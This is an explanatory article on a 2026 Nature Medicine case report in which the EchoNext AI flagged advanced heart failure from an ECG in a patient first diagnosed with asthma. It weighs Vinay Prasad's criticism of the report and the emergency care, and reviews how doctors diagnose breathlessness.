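# The Nature Medicine report of AI detecting heart failure from an ECG, and Vinay Prasad's criticism of it

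## The patient, the AI tool and the dispute

On 22 June 2026, Nature Medicine published "A case of artificial intelligence-enhanced diagnostics leading to heart transplantation", by H. S. Hartman and sixteen colleagues. It describes a 45-year-old man whom emergency doctors in New York treated for asthma and sent home. EchoNext, an AI model that looks for signs of heart disease in a routine ECG, flagged his result, and a scan a week later showed that his heart was barely pumping. He eventually received a transplant. The New York Times ran the story the same day, and Gina Kolata opened her article, *Doctors thought it was asthma. A.I. flagged a serious heart problem* (2026), by writing that AI "most likely saved" his life. Within a month, Vinay Prasad attacked both the paper and the Times article in *AI will beat your doctor*. Prasad, an oncologist, thinks that AI already diagnoses better than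 many doctors, and he is glad the software was there. But he thinks that the patient received poor care, that the case was poorly reported, and that an ordinary examination of the heart should have caught the problem before the software did.

The article's text was not available for this account, which relies on the hospital's summary of the case, press and broadcast coverage, and descriptions by people who had read the article.

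Pierre Elias, the article's last author, is a cardiologist at Columbia University and medical director for artificial intelligence at NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital group that treated the patient. He leads the laboratory that developed EchoNext and has founded a company to market it. Prasad is a professor of epidemiology and biostatistics at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and, as Clinical Trials Arena (2026) noted, a practising specialist in cancers and diseases of the blood. He returned to UCSF after a period at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where he directed the centre for biological products and served as chief medical and scientific officer. He had only recently left government when he wrote about the case.

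### The emergency visit

Louie Quiros, a caregiver and security guard, came to the emergency department of NewYork-Presbyterian Queens in February 2025. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection* gives the hospital's account of what followed. Quiros had had four days of worsening shortness of breath and a cough that brought up phlegm. He had recently breathed wildfire smoke, according to Kolata on a trip to California. His heart was beating fast and the doctors heard less air than usual moving in both lungs, but his oxygen level was normal and a chest X-ray showed nothing wrong.

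Two of his tests concerned the heart. One, a blood test, showed what NewYork-Presbyterian calls a "mildly increased marker of cardiac injury"; his other laboratory results were normal. The summary does not name the marker, but Prasad says it is almost surely troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is injured. Doctors measure troponin mainly to look for a heart attack, though other strains on the heart can also raise it.

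The other was an electrocardiogram (ECG or EKG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the chest, arms and legs. Laura Hagopian, an emergency physician, explains how doctors read one in a podcast episode about the case, Code & Cure's *AI Caught The Heart Failure Nobody Saw*. Each heartbeat leaves a small bump as the signal crosses the upper chambers, a tall spike as it crosses the lower chambers (which pump blood to the lungs and body), and a last wave as the system recharges. Doctors check the shape of these waves and the intervals between them, mainly for irregular rhythms and signs of a heart attack. They do not usually rely on an ECG to judge the heart's structure, because it registers the walls and valves only through their effect on the electrical signal.

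Quiros's ECG was abnormal. Kolata reports that it did not point to a clear diagnosis but raised the possibility of coronary heart disease, a narrowing of the arteries that feed the heart muscle. That would have been unusual at 45, and he turned out not to have it.

The doctors diagnosed him with asthma. They gave him steroids and a bronchodilator, a drug that opens the airways, and when his symptoms improved they sent him home with asthma medicine and an inhaler. Asthma and heart failure can feel similar to a patient. When the left side of the heart pumps weakly, blood backs up into the vessels of the lungs. Fluid can then seep into the lung tissue and make breathing hard, and some patients wheeze.

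### The flag and the scan

NewYork-Presbyterian was then running a clinical trial called SAGE (Structural Heart Disease Diagnosis using Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department). Structural heart disease is disease of the heart's muscle, valves or chambers, and EchoNext estimates from an ECG whether a patient has it. Elias describes the general idea, which he calls opportunistic screening, in a video that the hospital produced, ReachMD's *Groundbreaking AI Models Transform Cardiovascular Diagnosis*. He says that since the hospital already has an ECG ordered for another reason, a computer may as well search it for undiagnosed disease.

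When EchoNext flags a patient, doctors need an echocardiogram, or echo, to confirm a diagnosis. This ultrasound scan shows the heart's chambers, valves and pumping directly. An ECG takes about five minutes, while an echo can take an hour, Hagopian says, and needs a trained technician to perform it and a physician to interpret it. As a result, far fewer patients get an echo. The trial tests whether AI screening of ECGs improves the detection and care of structural heart disease among emergency patients.

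EchoNext rated Quiros as high risk. Elias recalls that his team ordered an echo "urgently", while Kolata reports that they called Quiros back one week after his visit. Elias told her that EchoNext reads an ECG less than ten minutes after the test. If it did so here, it flagged Quiros on the day of his visit, quite possibly before he left the building. Elias, Kolata and the hospital's summary all leave out when a person first saw the flag, whether the emergency doctors ever saw it, and what happened during the week.

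The echo revealed advanced cardiomyopathy, which is disease of the heart muscle, and an ejection fraction of 10%. The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the left ventricle, the chamber that supplies the body, that the heart pumps out with each beat:

ejection fraction = (volume when full − volume left after the beat) ÷ volume when full

A healthy heart pumps out more than half the blood in its ventricle with each beat. Someone at 10% could still pass for an asthma patient, because an enlarged, fast-beating heart can keep a person going for a while, with little in reserve. In round figures, which are not Quiros's measurements, a healthy ventricle that fills to 120 millilitres and pumps out 72 has an ejection fraction of 60%. At 70 beats a minute, it moves about 5 litres of blood a minute. A diseased ventricle that has stretched to hold 300 millilitres and pumps out only 30 has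 an ejection fraction of 10%, but at 120 beats a minute it still moves 3.6 litres a minute.

Quiros's mitral valve, which should stop blood from flowing backwards out of the left ventricle, was also leaking, so part of even that 10% was probably going the wrong way. The general name for his condition is heart failure, which means that the heart still beats but cannot pump enough blood, or can do so only at abnormally high pressure.

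### From diagnosis to transplant

Genetic testing found a rare variant in the LMNA gene, which carries instructions for proteins that support the cell nucleus. Doctors associate such variants with sudden cardiac death and with dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart enlarges and pumps weakly. Hagopian says that the mutation often produces no symptoms until it kills, and that nobody tests the whole population for it. The finding gave Quiros's doctors an explanation for his weak heart that didn't involve wildfire smoke or narrowed arteries.

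His doctors first tried heart failure drugs, but he kept getting worse. They put in a temporary mechanical pump to support his circulation, and then surgeons at NewYork-Presbyterian and Weill Cornell Medicine gave him a heart transplant six months after the diagnosis. His visit was in February 2025 and his echo was a week later, so the transplant would have been in August or early September. He was home by the time of the podcast.

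Kolata's story goes straight from the genetic result to the transplant, leaving out the drugs and the pump. Those missing months matter when judging how much the AI's flag helped him. The drugs he received after the diagnosis did not halt his decline. But because of the diagnosis, doctors were already treating him for heart failure when he got worse, instead of first meeting him in a crisis. Nobody can know how long he would have lived without the diagnosis.

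### Where the accounts differ

The four accounts below agree on the outline of the story but differ on Quiros's condition when he arrived, and much of the dispute depends on that.

| Detail | NewYork-Presbyterian | Kolata, New York Times | Prasad | Code & Cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | Productive | Coughing up blood | No mention | Cough, no detail |
| Breathing | Worsening for four days; reduced breath sounds | Harder and harder for four days; "wasn't getting much air to his lungs" | Shortness of breath | Trouble breathing |
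| Oxygen level | Normal | No figure or test result | No mention | No mention |
| Smoking | No mention | No mention | "Smoker" | "Some tobacco use" |
| Wildfire smoke | Recent exposure | Recent exposure, in California | No mention | Possible exposure |
| Marker of cardiac injury | Mildly raised | No mention | Raised, "almost surely" troponin | No mention |
| ECG | Recorded; no findings given | Abnormal, without a clear diagnosis | "Clearly abnormal" | "Some abnormalities" |

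The two descriptions of the cough may both be true, since phlegm can contain blood. Kolata attributes the detail about blood to Quiros himself, while the hospital's wording reads more like a clinical note. The difference matters because asthma does not typically cause bloody phlegm, but a lung infection, a clot in the lungs or fluid from a failing heart can. Neither account establishes whether Quiros mentioned blood to the emergency doctors. If he did, asthma was a weaker explanation than the hospital's summary suggests.

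The accounts of the patient's breathing probably don't contradict each other. Breath sounds are what a doctor hears through a stethoscope, and they can be faint in a patient whose blood oxygen is normal. Kolata's phrase about air not reaching the lungs may well be a plain-English version of "reduced breath sounds". But many readers will have taken it to mean that he was short of oxygen, and sending a patient home in that state would be much more serious.

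The omission of the patient's smoking is harder to explain away. Prasad and Hagopian both discuss the article directly and mention tobacco, so the detail very likely comes from the article itself. Their wording differs in strength, and neither reports how much he smoked or for how long. The hospital's summary and the Times story, both written for people who wouldn't read the article, leave it out. Smoking raises the risk of coronary disease, so it affects how seriously a doctor should have taken the hint of that disease in the ECG. It also damages the lungs, which could have made a lung problem seem the more likely cause of his symptoms. In Kolata's story, Elias describes an "otherwise healthy 45-year-old" with "mild shortness of breath", while Prasad describes the same man as a 45-year-old smoker with a raised cardiac marker and an abnormal ECG.

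Prasad also leaves out details that made asthma more plausible: the cough, the wildfire smoke, the normal oxygen level and the improvement after treatment. Hagopian includes most of those details but leaves out the raised marker, and she reaches the opposite view of the visit. She says that shortness of breath that follows wildfire smoke and improves after a breathing treatment "doesn't scream heart disease".

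## The case made by the authors and their supporters

Supporters of the Nature Medicine article credit EchoNext with three different abilities, often together. They say that AI finds patterns in ECGs that no person can see, that it catches abnormalities a doctor could see but misses on a busy shift, and that having a computer read every ECG will find sick patients whom nobody suspected of heart disease. Each claim could be true without the other two, and Quiros's case supports some much better than others.

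The article's conclusion, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors*, is fairly modest. Hartman and colleagues call Quiros the first patient to have a heart transplant after AI detected his advanced heart failure. They credit the same software with two other firsts: one patient had a narrowed aortic valve replaced through a catheter, and another had surgery to repair a leaking mitral valve. They write that the cases show the "real-world applicability of AI-based diagnostics". Although Quiros's heart failure was already advanced, they suggest that AI could improve detection, particularly early in a disease, when treatment may work best.

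The stronger claim, that a person could never have spotted the problem on the ECG, comes from interviews and from the company that sells EchoNext. The authors do not make it in those passages.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Elias was describing EchoNext this way long before the article appeared. In Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025), he recalls learning in medical school that an ECG can't reveal heart failure or valve disease. He says he has since read more than 10,000 ECGs and still "can't look at an ECG and see what an AI model is seeing". He makes the same point in ColumbiaDoctors' *Can AI Help Cardiologists Diagnose Structural Heart Disease?*, an interview on the university's website for patients. Elias's company, Pathway Labs, describes EchoNext in a launch announcement (2026) as detecting conditions "that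 clinicians cannot", and one of the company's investors calls the disease "imperceptible to the human eye".

Structural heart disease may cause faint changes across all 12 leads of a standard ECG (12 views of the same electrical activity) instead of one oddly shaped wave. Elias's team trained EchoNext on a huge number of ECGs paired with echocardiograms, so the software could learn which faint differences go with disease even if no doctor had described them. In the Code & Cure episode, Hagopian finds it striking that the software may use patterns that physicians don't recognize as meaningful. EchoNext also found more structural heart disease than 13 cardiologists did from the same ECGs.

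The claim may well be true in general, but Quiros's ECG is poor evidence for it because people can see that something is wrong with the ECG. Hagopian says she can see some abnormalities herself. Roxana Mehran, the president of the American College of Cardiology, told Kolata that the ECG was abnormal. Elias agrees, and in Kolata's paraphrase, he counts it among the things that can seem obvious on closer examination.

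Elias answers that seeing an abnormality is much easier than knowing what it means. He told Kolata that it would be "shocking" for someone to conclude from this ECG that a patient like Quiros had "horrendous heart failure". He is probably right, but EchoNext didn't reach that conclusion either. It rated Quiros as at high risk of structural heart disease, a much broader category, and only an echo showed how bad his condition was. To do as well as the software, a doctor would only have had to decide that Quiros needed an echo, not guess that his ejection fraction was 10%. Mehran thinks a cardiologist with time to think would have ordered one.

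A fairer test would be to mix Quiros's ECG with several hundred others and ask cardiologists who don't know his story which patients they would send for a scan. If most of them didn't pick him, the case would start to support the idea that EchoNext detected something people can't see. Mehran, Hagopian and Prasad all judged the ECG after learning the outcome, which makes a warning sign easier to find. Elias has a good point here, though it doesn't establish that the pattern was invisible.

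It would also help to know what in the ECG led to the flag. Hagopian's co-host, an AI researcher, explains that some methods can highlight the part of an ECG that most influenced a model's output. However, the highlighted part may mean nothing to a doctor. If it turned out to be an abnormality that doctors already learn to recognise, EchoNext would seem to be doing what a careful doctor could do, rather than detecting something doctors can't.

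### Abnormalities that busy doctors pass over

Mehran makes a different argument for the software, and it fits the case better. She works at Mount Sinai, a separate New York hospital system, and is not one of the article's authors. She told Kolata that a cardiologist in a quiet office would have asked for an echo after seeing this ECG, but that the need for one is all too easy to overlook in a busy emergency room. She said she sees this kind of story "all the time".

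Because heart problems in women and patients of colour often go unnoticed, she also sees the case as an example of how AI could reduce disparities in care, but one man's case can't establish that. Her comparison between the office and the emergency room is more useful because it attributes the miss to working conditions. In her view, doctors already know enough to act on an ECG like this one but don't always have the time or attention to do it.

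Hagopian's account of the visit adds another reason why the doctors might have passed over the ECG. She explains that doctors consider the patient's history and blood tests as well as the ECG when deciding whether to order an echo. She would have worried about the heart if the patient had swollen legs, had been getting worse for a couple of weeks, was short of breath on the stairs and had a high level of BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. Quiros's history didn't fit that description. Hagopian adds that she can't get a full echo in the emergency room, so she has to order one and send the patient to a separate laboratory.

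Her version leaves out the raised cardiac marker, but it shows how the emergency doctors could have noticed that the ECG was abnormal and sent Quiros home anyway. They had the smoke as an explanation for his breathing, and his improvement seemed to confirm it, but the ECG remained unexplained.

EchoNext works from the ECG, so neither the smoke nor the improvement could have made it less likely to flag a problem. It also doesn't have to hurry to see other patients. A second reader is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, and this is probably the best argument for having software check the ECGs of patients whom doctors have already examined. But software that ignores a patient's history will also flag people whose history would rightly have reassured a doctor.

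"The ECG is abnormal, but many ECGs are abnormal," Elias also told Kolata, and ordering an echo for every one of them would "probably bankrupt health care". His team analyses nearly 500,000 ECGs a year. If one in five were abnormal (a made-up proportion), scanning all of those patients would take about 100,000 echoes. Doctors therefore can't order an echo for most patients with abnormal ECGs, and some of the patients they don't scan will be seriously ill. Elias offers a way to pick out the patients who are most likely to need a scan.

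That is a strong argument for the software if it sorts patients well, but a weaker defence of what happened to Quiros, because nobody in this dispute wants an echo for every abnormal ECG. Prasad wants one for a 45-year-old smoker who is short of breath and has both an abnormal ECG and a raised cardiac marker. Far fewer patients fit that description than have an abnormal ECG, and a hospital could afford to scan them all.

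If Prasad is right that the ECG was plainly abnormal, the case would not support the idea that AI sees what people can't. It would still support the idea that AI catches what busy doctors miss, arguably more strongly, because the doctors would have sent the patient home despite a visible warning and the software would have caught their mistake. Prasad agrees that AI can help catch doctors' errors, and writes, "Thank God we had AI." He and Mehran give much the same account of what EchoNext did for Quiros, but they disagree about how forgivable the miss was.

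This is an awkward argument for a hospital to make about its own patient, because the more obvious the abnormality was, the worse the hospital's emergency care looks. The argument also allows for other remedies. If a cardiologist in a quiet office would have ordered the echo, a hospital could have a cardiologist review the ECGs of breathless patients the next morning and perhaps catch the same case. EchoNext may well be cheaper and faster, but we can't tell from this case because nobody tried the alternative.

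### Patients whom nobody suspected

Elias started the project after losing a patient. He told Physics World that another hospital had transferred someone to him with critical valve disease, diagnosed too late for him to help. "You can't take care of the patient you don't know about," he said. He often points out that doctors can use colonoscopies and mammograms to look for cancer in people who feel well, but have nothing similar for most forms of heart disease. He proposes to fill that gap with opportunistic screening of ECGs. In *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, he estimates that doctors will perform 400 million ECGs worldwide this year and describes each one as a chance to screen.

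EchoNext could find new patients even if it were only as good as a cardiologist, because it would check every ECG for structural disease, which doctors don't usually do. The main evidence comes from a study in which EchoNext ran on the ECGs of nearly 85,000 patients without their doctors' knowledge. The researchers estimated that about 2,000 more people might have been diagnosed if everyone it flagged had gone for an echocardiogram.

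Quiros only partly fits the comparison with a mammogram, which is for people without symptoms. The automatic reading of his ECG did lead Elias's team to call him back, but he had come to the hospital with symptoms, and his doctors had already thought to test his heart. A closer equivalent would be someone who feels fine, has a routine ECG before a knee operation and learns that a heart valve is failing. Quiros is better described as a patient with symptoms whose diagnosis the doctors missed, which makes his case relevant to Mehran's argument.

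Finding such patients is also only the first step. Hagopian says she would quite like to run all her ECGs through EchoNext, but she wonders how soon a flagged patient would need an echo, and whether a primary care doctor should send someone who is short of breath to the emergency room if the software flags the ECG. Somebody also has to arrange the scans, tell patients the results and deal with the false alarms.

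David Majure, who directs the heart transplant service that treated Quiros, told NewYork-Presbyterian that Quiros survived because of "a chain of people, decisions, and timing", in which EchoNext was "one important link". He credits EchoNext with helping the team recognise the problem earlier and act faster. The chain also included whoever read the flag and arranged the echo, the doctors who found the genetic variant and kept Quiros alive on a pump, and the surgeons. Quiros was also lucky to go to a hospital that was running the trial.

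Pathway Labs makes a much bolder claim in its announcement, calling this the world's first heart transplant "due to AI detection of disease". That is a strange way to put it, since Quiros needed a transplant because his heart was failing. NewYork-Presbyterian (2026), which has invested in the company, is more careful and says in a press release that EchoNext "helped guide the care" of the patient. Majure's version is the easiest to defend because it doesn't depend on whether a person could have read the ECG, and it would still be true if Quiros's doctors would have found the disease a few weeks later without the software.

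Elias and his co-authors do not appear to have replied publicly to Prasad. Elias had already addressed one of Prasad's objections when he commented on abnormal ECGs in Kolata's story, which appeared before Prasad's post. In those comments he did not discuss the raised cardiac marker. Prasad thinks the marker should have changed the doctors' decision, and he wants to see its exact value. In August 2026, the healthcare research firm Advisory Board summarised the case in *A routine ED visit, a life-saving AI catch*, which repeats what Elias and Mehran told Kolata and mentions neither Prasad's criticism nor any response to it.

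## Vinay Prasad's case against the report

In his July 2026 post, Prasad writes that AI has already surpassed many doctors at making diagnoses and advising patients on treatment, and that it will soon surpass even great ones. But he thinks Quiros's story is bad evidence for this.

The published accounts support Prasad's claims that the patient had an abnormal ECG and a raised cardiac marker and was discharged, but he is inferring that the marker was troponin. He also suspects that the emergency doctors wrote dishonest notes, but gives no evidence for this.

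### How far AI has surpassed doctors

One recent study supports Prasad's view of AI, within limits. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested o1, a language model from OpenAI, on the records of randomly chosen emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and two specialists in internal medicine received the text of each record as it stood at three moments: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after an emergency doctor's evaluation, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors, who had worked out the final diagnosis from the full record, then scored the lists without knowing which came from the model.

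That preprint covers 79 cases, and the version that Science published in April 2026 covers 76. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, includes a table of results for the 76 cases at the nurse's first assessment. The model listed the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67.1% of cases (51 patients), against 55.3% for the doctors. The medical reference service epocrates gives a range of 50.0% to 55.3% for the doctors, which is 38 patients for one and 42 for the other. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and has released stronger models since.

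Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper but objected to its press release, which said the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he pointed out that the model had only offered second opinions on the diagnosis. It had not made decisions in real time or managed patients.

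That difference matters for Quiros. His doctors had already thought of his heart, or they wouldn't have ordered an ECG and a cardiac marker. A list with "heart failure" in third place might not have changed what they did next. They had to decide whether he could safely go home. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions often depend more on such questions than on diagnostic accuracy. Their experiment included only admitted patients, so it can't show how well a model would spot a seriously ill person whom doctors were about to discharge.

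EchoNext is also a very different kind of AI from o1. It analyses the ECG signal itself, while o1 read only text. The Boston study therefore supports Prasad's general statement about AI, but it isn't evidence about the software that flagged Quiros.

### The work-up that Quiros did not get

Prasad's main argument is about the emergency visit. He thinks a breathless 45-year-old man who smokes needs heart tests on those facts alone, and he jokes about sending his malpractice-lawyer friends to any hospital that disagrees. The doctors in Queens did test the heart, and both the ECG and the marker were abnormal. Prasad says they should then have done a full cardiac work-up, including an echo, instead of sending Quiros home with "albuterol and a prayer" (albuterol is a common bronchodilator).

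The test results make his argument much stronger. Doctors could reasonably disagree about how hard to look for heart disease in a man who has just been breathing wildfire smoke, but ordering two heart tests and then sending him home when both are abnormal is harder to defend.

Prasad writes that most doctors would agree with him, though he cites no guideline or survey. He calls the ECG "clearly abnormal" and includes a comment on it from John Mandrola, a cardiologist who hosts the podcast This Week in Cardiology (2026). Mandrola had discussed AI reading of ECGs on the podcast on 26 June, four days after the Nature Medicine article appeared, although the episode's description doesn't mention Quiros.

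Among other clinicians, Roxana Mehran comes close to Prasad's view of the ECG, though she blames a busy emergency room and doesn't call the care poor. Laura Hagopian, the emergency physician on Code & Cure, disagrees with him most clearly, but she doesn't address the combination of marker, ECG and symptoms that his argument depends on.

Prasad is vague about how soon Quiros needed an echo. If he means before Quiros left the hospital, that is a much stricter standard than a referral for a scan that week. Quiros got his echo about a week later, because of EchoNext. Neither Kolata nor the hospital mentions any plan by the emergency doctors to follow up the abnormal results. If they had booked him an appointment with a cardiologist, their decision would look much better, and the software would have saved less time.

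### The unnamed marker

Prasad complains that the article doesn't name the marker or give its level, and NewYork-Presbyterian doesn't give the level either. His guess that it was troponin is probably right, because troponin is the standard blood marker for injury to heart muscle.

The significance of Quiros's troponin result depends on how high it was. Laboratories usually set the upper limit so that about 99 in 100 healthy people fall below it. A racing heart or a serious infection can push the level slightly above the limit, so a doctor might reasonably have attributed such a result to whatever was wrong with Quiros's lungs. A result ten times the limit would have been very hard to explain by asthma. It would also help to know whether the doctors repeated the test after a few hours. A rising level suggests a new injury, while a steady one suggests a long-standing problem. Quiros's inherited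 disease might well have produced a steady level.

Prasad is right to want to know the marker's level, but his own judgment of the care depends on it too. Without it, he can't tell how strong the warning was, and so he can't tell how badly the doctors erred when they discharged Quiros. He still describes the care as "what appears to be borderline malpractice", which seems harsh if the marker was barely raised.

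He also predicts that Quiros could have sued if the AI had not flagged his ECG, and that the hospital would have settled. Nobody can test that prediction, because the AI did flag it. If Prasad is right, the AI may have helped the hospital avoid a settlement as well as helping the patient.

### The suspicion about the notes

In his strongest criticism, Prasad writes that he is "deeply suspicious" that the clinical note is dishonest about the physical examination. He suggests that Quiros may have had swollen neck veins, crackling sounds at the bases of both lungs, and legs so swollen with fluid that pressing them left a dent. These are classic signs of blood and fluid backing up behind a failing heart. Presumably Prasad finds it hard to believe that a man with an ejection fraction of 10% had none of them.

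The hospital reports a fast heartbeat and reduced breath sounds, but doesn't mention Quiros's neck veins or legs. There are several possible explanations that don't involve a lie. He may not have had the signs. When heart failure develops slowly, the lymph vessels in the lungs can adapt and drain much of the extra fluid, so some very sick patients have clear lungs. His normal oxygen level and chest X-ray would fit this. The doctors may also have missed the signs in a hurried examination, which would be poor care but not dishonesty, or recorded signs that the article left out. The note would be dishonest only if a doctor described an examination that didn't happen or findings that weren't true, and Prasad points to nothing that suggests either.

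Prasad's request for the raw images is more useful than his suspicion. He says he could see the echo but not the chest X-ray, which the hospital describes as showing no abnormalities. A badly enlarged heart often casts a wide shadow on an X-ray. If independent radiologists saw an enlarged heart on this one, Prasad would have good evidence that the doctors had missed another warning. If they saw a normal heart, the emergency doctors' mistake would be easier to understand.

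### Whether anyone said that AI had surpassed doctors

Prasad gives several very different versions of the claim he is attacking. He objects to a news story "claiming that AI found heart failure by reading an EKG". That claim is only slightly wrong, because it leaves out the echo. He also says the article claims AI can do "what no doctor did", which is true in the narrow sense that the doctors who saw Quiros that day didn't make the diagnosis. By the end of the post, he is attacking the claim that AI "has transcended physicians".

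The published quotations from the article don't support that last version. In them, Hartman and colleagues say only that AI diagnostics can be applied in practice and could improve disease detection.

Elias makes stronger claims when he speaks for himself. In a statement that Medical Economics quotes, he refers to conditions that the human eye can't detect "and may otherwise be missed", which conflates what people can't see with what they overlook. Kolata makes a similar claim in her own words. In *Doctors thought it was asthma. AI flagged a serious heart problem* (2026), The Star's reprint of her story, she writes that the researchers were looking for "patterns a human would not detect". She adds that the hope is for AI to augment doctors' skills, not replace them.

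Elias and Kolata did say that software can beat people at one task, finding signs of structural heart disease in an ECG. That claim is much narrower than saying that software has transcended physicians, and Prasad's criticism would have been stronger if he had quoted what they said.

Prasad's objection is in some tension with his own view that AI has already surpassed many doctors, since software catching what the doctors on duty had missed looks like an example of that. He would probably reply that the software only made up for "what seems like poor medical care", and that a fair test would compare it with a doctor who was doing the job properly. That is the right comparison for judging whether AI has gone beyond what medicine can do. But a patient in an emergency room gets whichever doctor is on shift, so it matters more to that patient whether the software improves on the care people actually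 receive.

### The journal and the newspaper

Prasad blames the editors of Nature Medicine for publishing the article. He finds it hard to believe they have any clinical expertise, says his intern would have written a better report, and wants the journal to put practising clinicians on its staff. He also mentions a cancer trial paper that the journal had to retract.

His complaint about the missing laboratory value is fair, but it is weak evidence of who works at the journal. He doesn't name any editors or describe their training. A practising doctor on the staff would quite likely have asked which marker was raised and by how much. But a good outside reviewer might have asked too, and an editor with a medical degree could still have cut the value to save space. Hagopian describes the piece as a correspondence article, and that short format may explain some of what is missing.

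Readers who commented under the post were, if anything, angrier than Prasad. One, who said he was a haematologist, guessed that the doctors had barely examined Quiros. Another called the phrase about the marker embarrassing and said the Times had been irresponsible about medicine for years.

Prasad says that the Times did its readers a disservice and that newspapers without medical experts on staff should stop covering medicine. Kolata did consult an outside expert, Mehran, so her readers could have learned that a person might have caught the problem. But her story left out Quiros's smoking and the raised marker, which an editor with medical training might have asked about.

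## Whether the emergency doctors should have caught it without AI

The doctors who saw Quiros had enough reason to look harder at his heart before they settled on asthma. They may not have needed a full echocardiogram that day. A blood test for heart strain or a few minutes with a bedside ultrasound probe could have changed their minds, but neither appears in the hospital's summary. Because this and a few other details are missing, nobody outside the hospital can tell whether the care was imperfect but acceptable or fell below professional standards.

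### How doctors sort out breathlessness

Several diseases can make an adult short of breath within days. Emergency doctors use the patient's history, an examination and some quick tests to narrow down the cause, and they try to rule out the most dangerous possibilities first.

| Possible cause | What points to it | Tests that help most |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Earlier attacks, a known trigger, wheezing | Airflow before and after a bronchodilator |
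| Lung infection | Fever, coloured phlegm, crackles over one part of the lung | Chest X-ray, blood tests |
| Blood clot in the lung | Sudden onset, one swollen calf, coughing blood, recent surgery or long travel | D-dimer blood test, then a CT scan |
| Heart attack | Chest pressure, though sometimes only breathlessness | Repeated ECGs and troponin tests |
| Heart failure | Breathlessness when lying flat or at night, swollen legs | Natriuretic peptides, ultrasound, echo |

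Quiros's phlegm suggested an infection, and the smoke made irritated airways likely. His fast heartbeat, his trip to California and the blood he later described coughing up could all have suggested a clot. The European Society of Cardiology's heart failure guideline (ESC, 2021), which was current in Europe when he visited, recommends a D-dimer test when doctors suspect a clot. D-dimer is a fragment that clots release into the blood as they break down.

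Heart failure is hard to recognise from a patient's history and physical examination alone. In *Does This Dyspneic Patient in the Emergency Department Have Congestive Heart Failure?* (2005), Wang, FitzGerald and colleagues pooled 18 studies of breathless emergency patients. Swollen neck veins had a likelihood ratio of 5.1, meaning they were about five times as common in patients with heart failure as in patients without it. That makes them strong evidence of heart failure, but only 39% of the patients with heart failure had them. A careful doctor could therefore have examined Quiros, found normal neck veins and missed the heart failure.

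Smoking, which Prasad stresses, had a ratio of 0.84 in the only study that measured it, and that study had just 89 patients. Smoking harms both the heart and the lungs, so knowing that a breathless patient smokes barely helps doctors tell which is causing the breathlessness.

Natriuretic peptides, a group of heart hormones, are more useful. Laboratories usually measure one called BNP or a related fragment called NT-proBNP. A low level is good evidence against heart failure. Wang and colleagues give a likelihood ratio of 0.11 for a BNP below 100 picograms per millilitre. A slightly high level means much less. In *Diagnosing Acute Heart Failure in the Emergency Department* (2016), Martindale, Wakai, Collins and colleagues found a ratio of 0.29 for levels between 100 and 200. Such a result counts as positive, yet it makes heart failure less likely than before the test.

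Bedside ultrasound is quick and fairly accurate. Fluid in the lungs produces bright vertical streaks called B-lines, and Martindale and colleagues report a positive likelihood ratio of 7.4 for them. The lung scan took less than a minute in one study that Silvers, Gemme and colleagues (2022) cite in *Clinical Policy*, written for the American College of Emergency Physicians.

The doctor can also point the probe at the heart. This is much cruder than the full echo that Laura Hagopian says she can't get in her emergency room, but it can show that a heart is weak. In the studies that Martindale and colleagues reviewed, about 81% of patients with acute heart failure had a heart that looked weak on a bedside scan. Quiros's ejection fraction was 10%, so the weakness should have been easier to spot than in most patients.

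### Reassuring results that can mislead

A troponin level that stays slightly high makes a heart attack less likely, and a busy doctor may then rule out a heart problem even though something is still injuring the heart muscle. The ESC notes that troponin is high in the vast majority of patients with acute heart failure. It can also be high in people with a lung clot or kidney disease. A slightly high level was therefore consistent with what Quiros turned out to have, but it didn't point specifically to heart failure and couldn't show how well his heart was pumping.

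The result may even have been normal for a man. Healthy men tend to have more troponin in their blood than healthy women. One widely used test has a shared upper limit of about 26 nanograms per litre and a limit for men of about 34, so a man with a level of 30 is above the shared limit but within the normal range for men. In August 2026, 18 months after Quiros's visit, cardiology societies published a new international definition of heart attack. The American College of Cardiology (ACC) explains in *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI* (2026) that the new definition supports separate limits for men and women and refines the criteria for telling new injury from long-standing injury.

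A clear chest X-ray is also less reassuring than it seems, because fluid shows up only once enough has collected. In Wang and colleagues' review, about 26% of heart failure patients had no visible enlargement of the heart, and 46% had no visible congestion in the veins of the lungs.

Researchers disagree about how much a clear X-ray should reassure a doctor. In one study of patients with a history of asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, lung damage that usually comes from smoking), a normal X-ray had a ratio of 0.11, as good as a low BNP. But deSouza and Martindale call a negative X-ray unhelpful in *Dyspnea Due to Acute Heart Failure Syndrome* (2019), which summarises a review of 57 studies and nearly 18,000 patients. Their conclusion is based on far more patients and probably applies better to Quiros, since the hospital mentions no earlier lung disease.

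Quiros's improvement after treatment was the most persuasive evidence for asthma, and it could easily have misled the doctors. A bronchodilator can slightly ease wheezing caused by heart failure, known as cardiac asthma, without helping the heart. Smoke may also have irritated his lungs when he already had heart failure, or he may have felt better after resting. The steroids can't explain a quick recovery, because they usually take hours to work.

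The doctors could have checked by having him blow into a meter before and after the bronchodilator. A large jump in airflow would have been much stronger evidence of asthma than his report of feeling better. The hospital's summary doesn't include this measurement. Even real wheezing makes heart failure less likely without ruling it out. Wang and colleagues give wheezing a likelihood ratio of 0.52, and 22% of their heart failure patients wheezed.

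### What the guidelines recommend

Cardiology societies mostly advise doctors on what to do once they suspect heart failure. They give much less advice on when to suspect it, which is the central question in the argument over Quiros.

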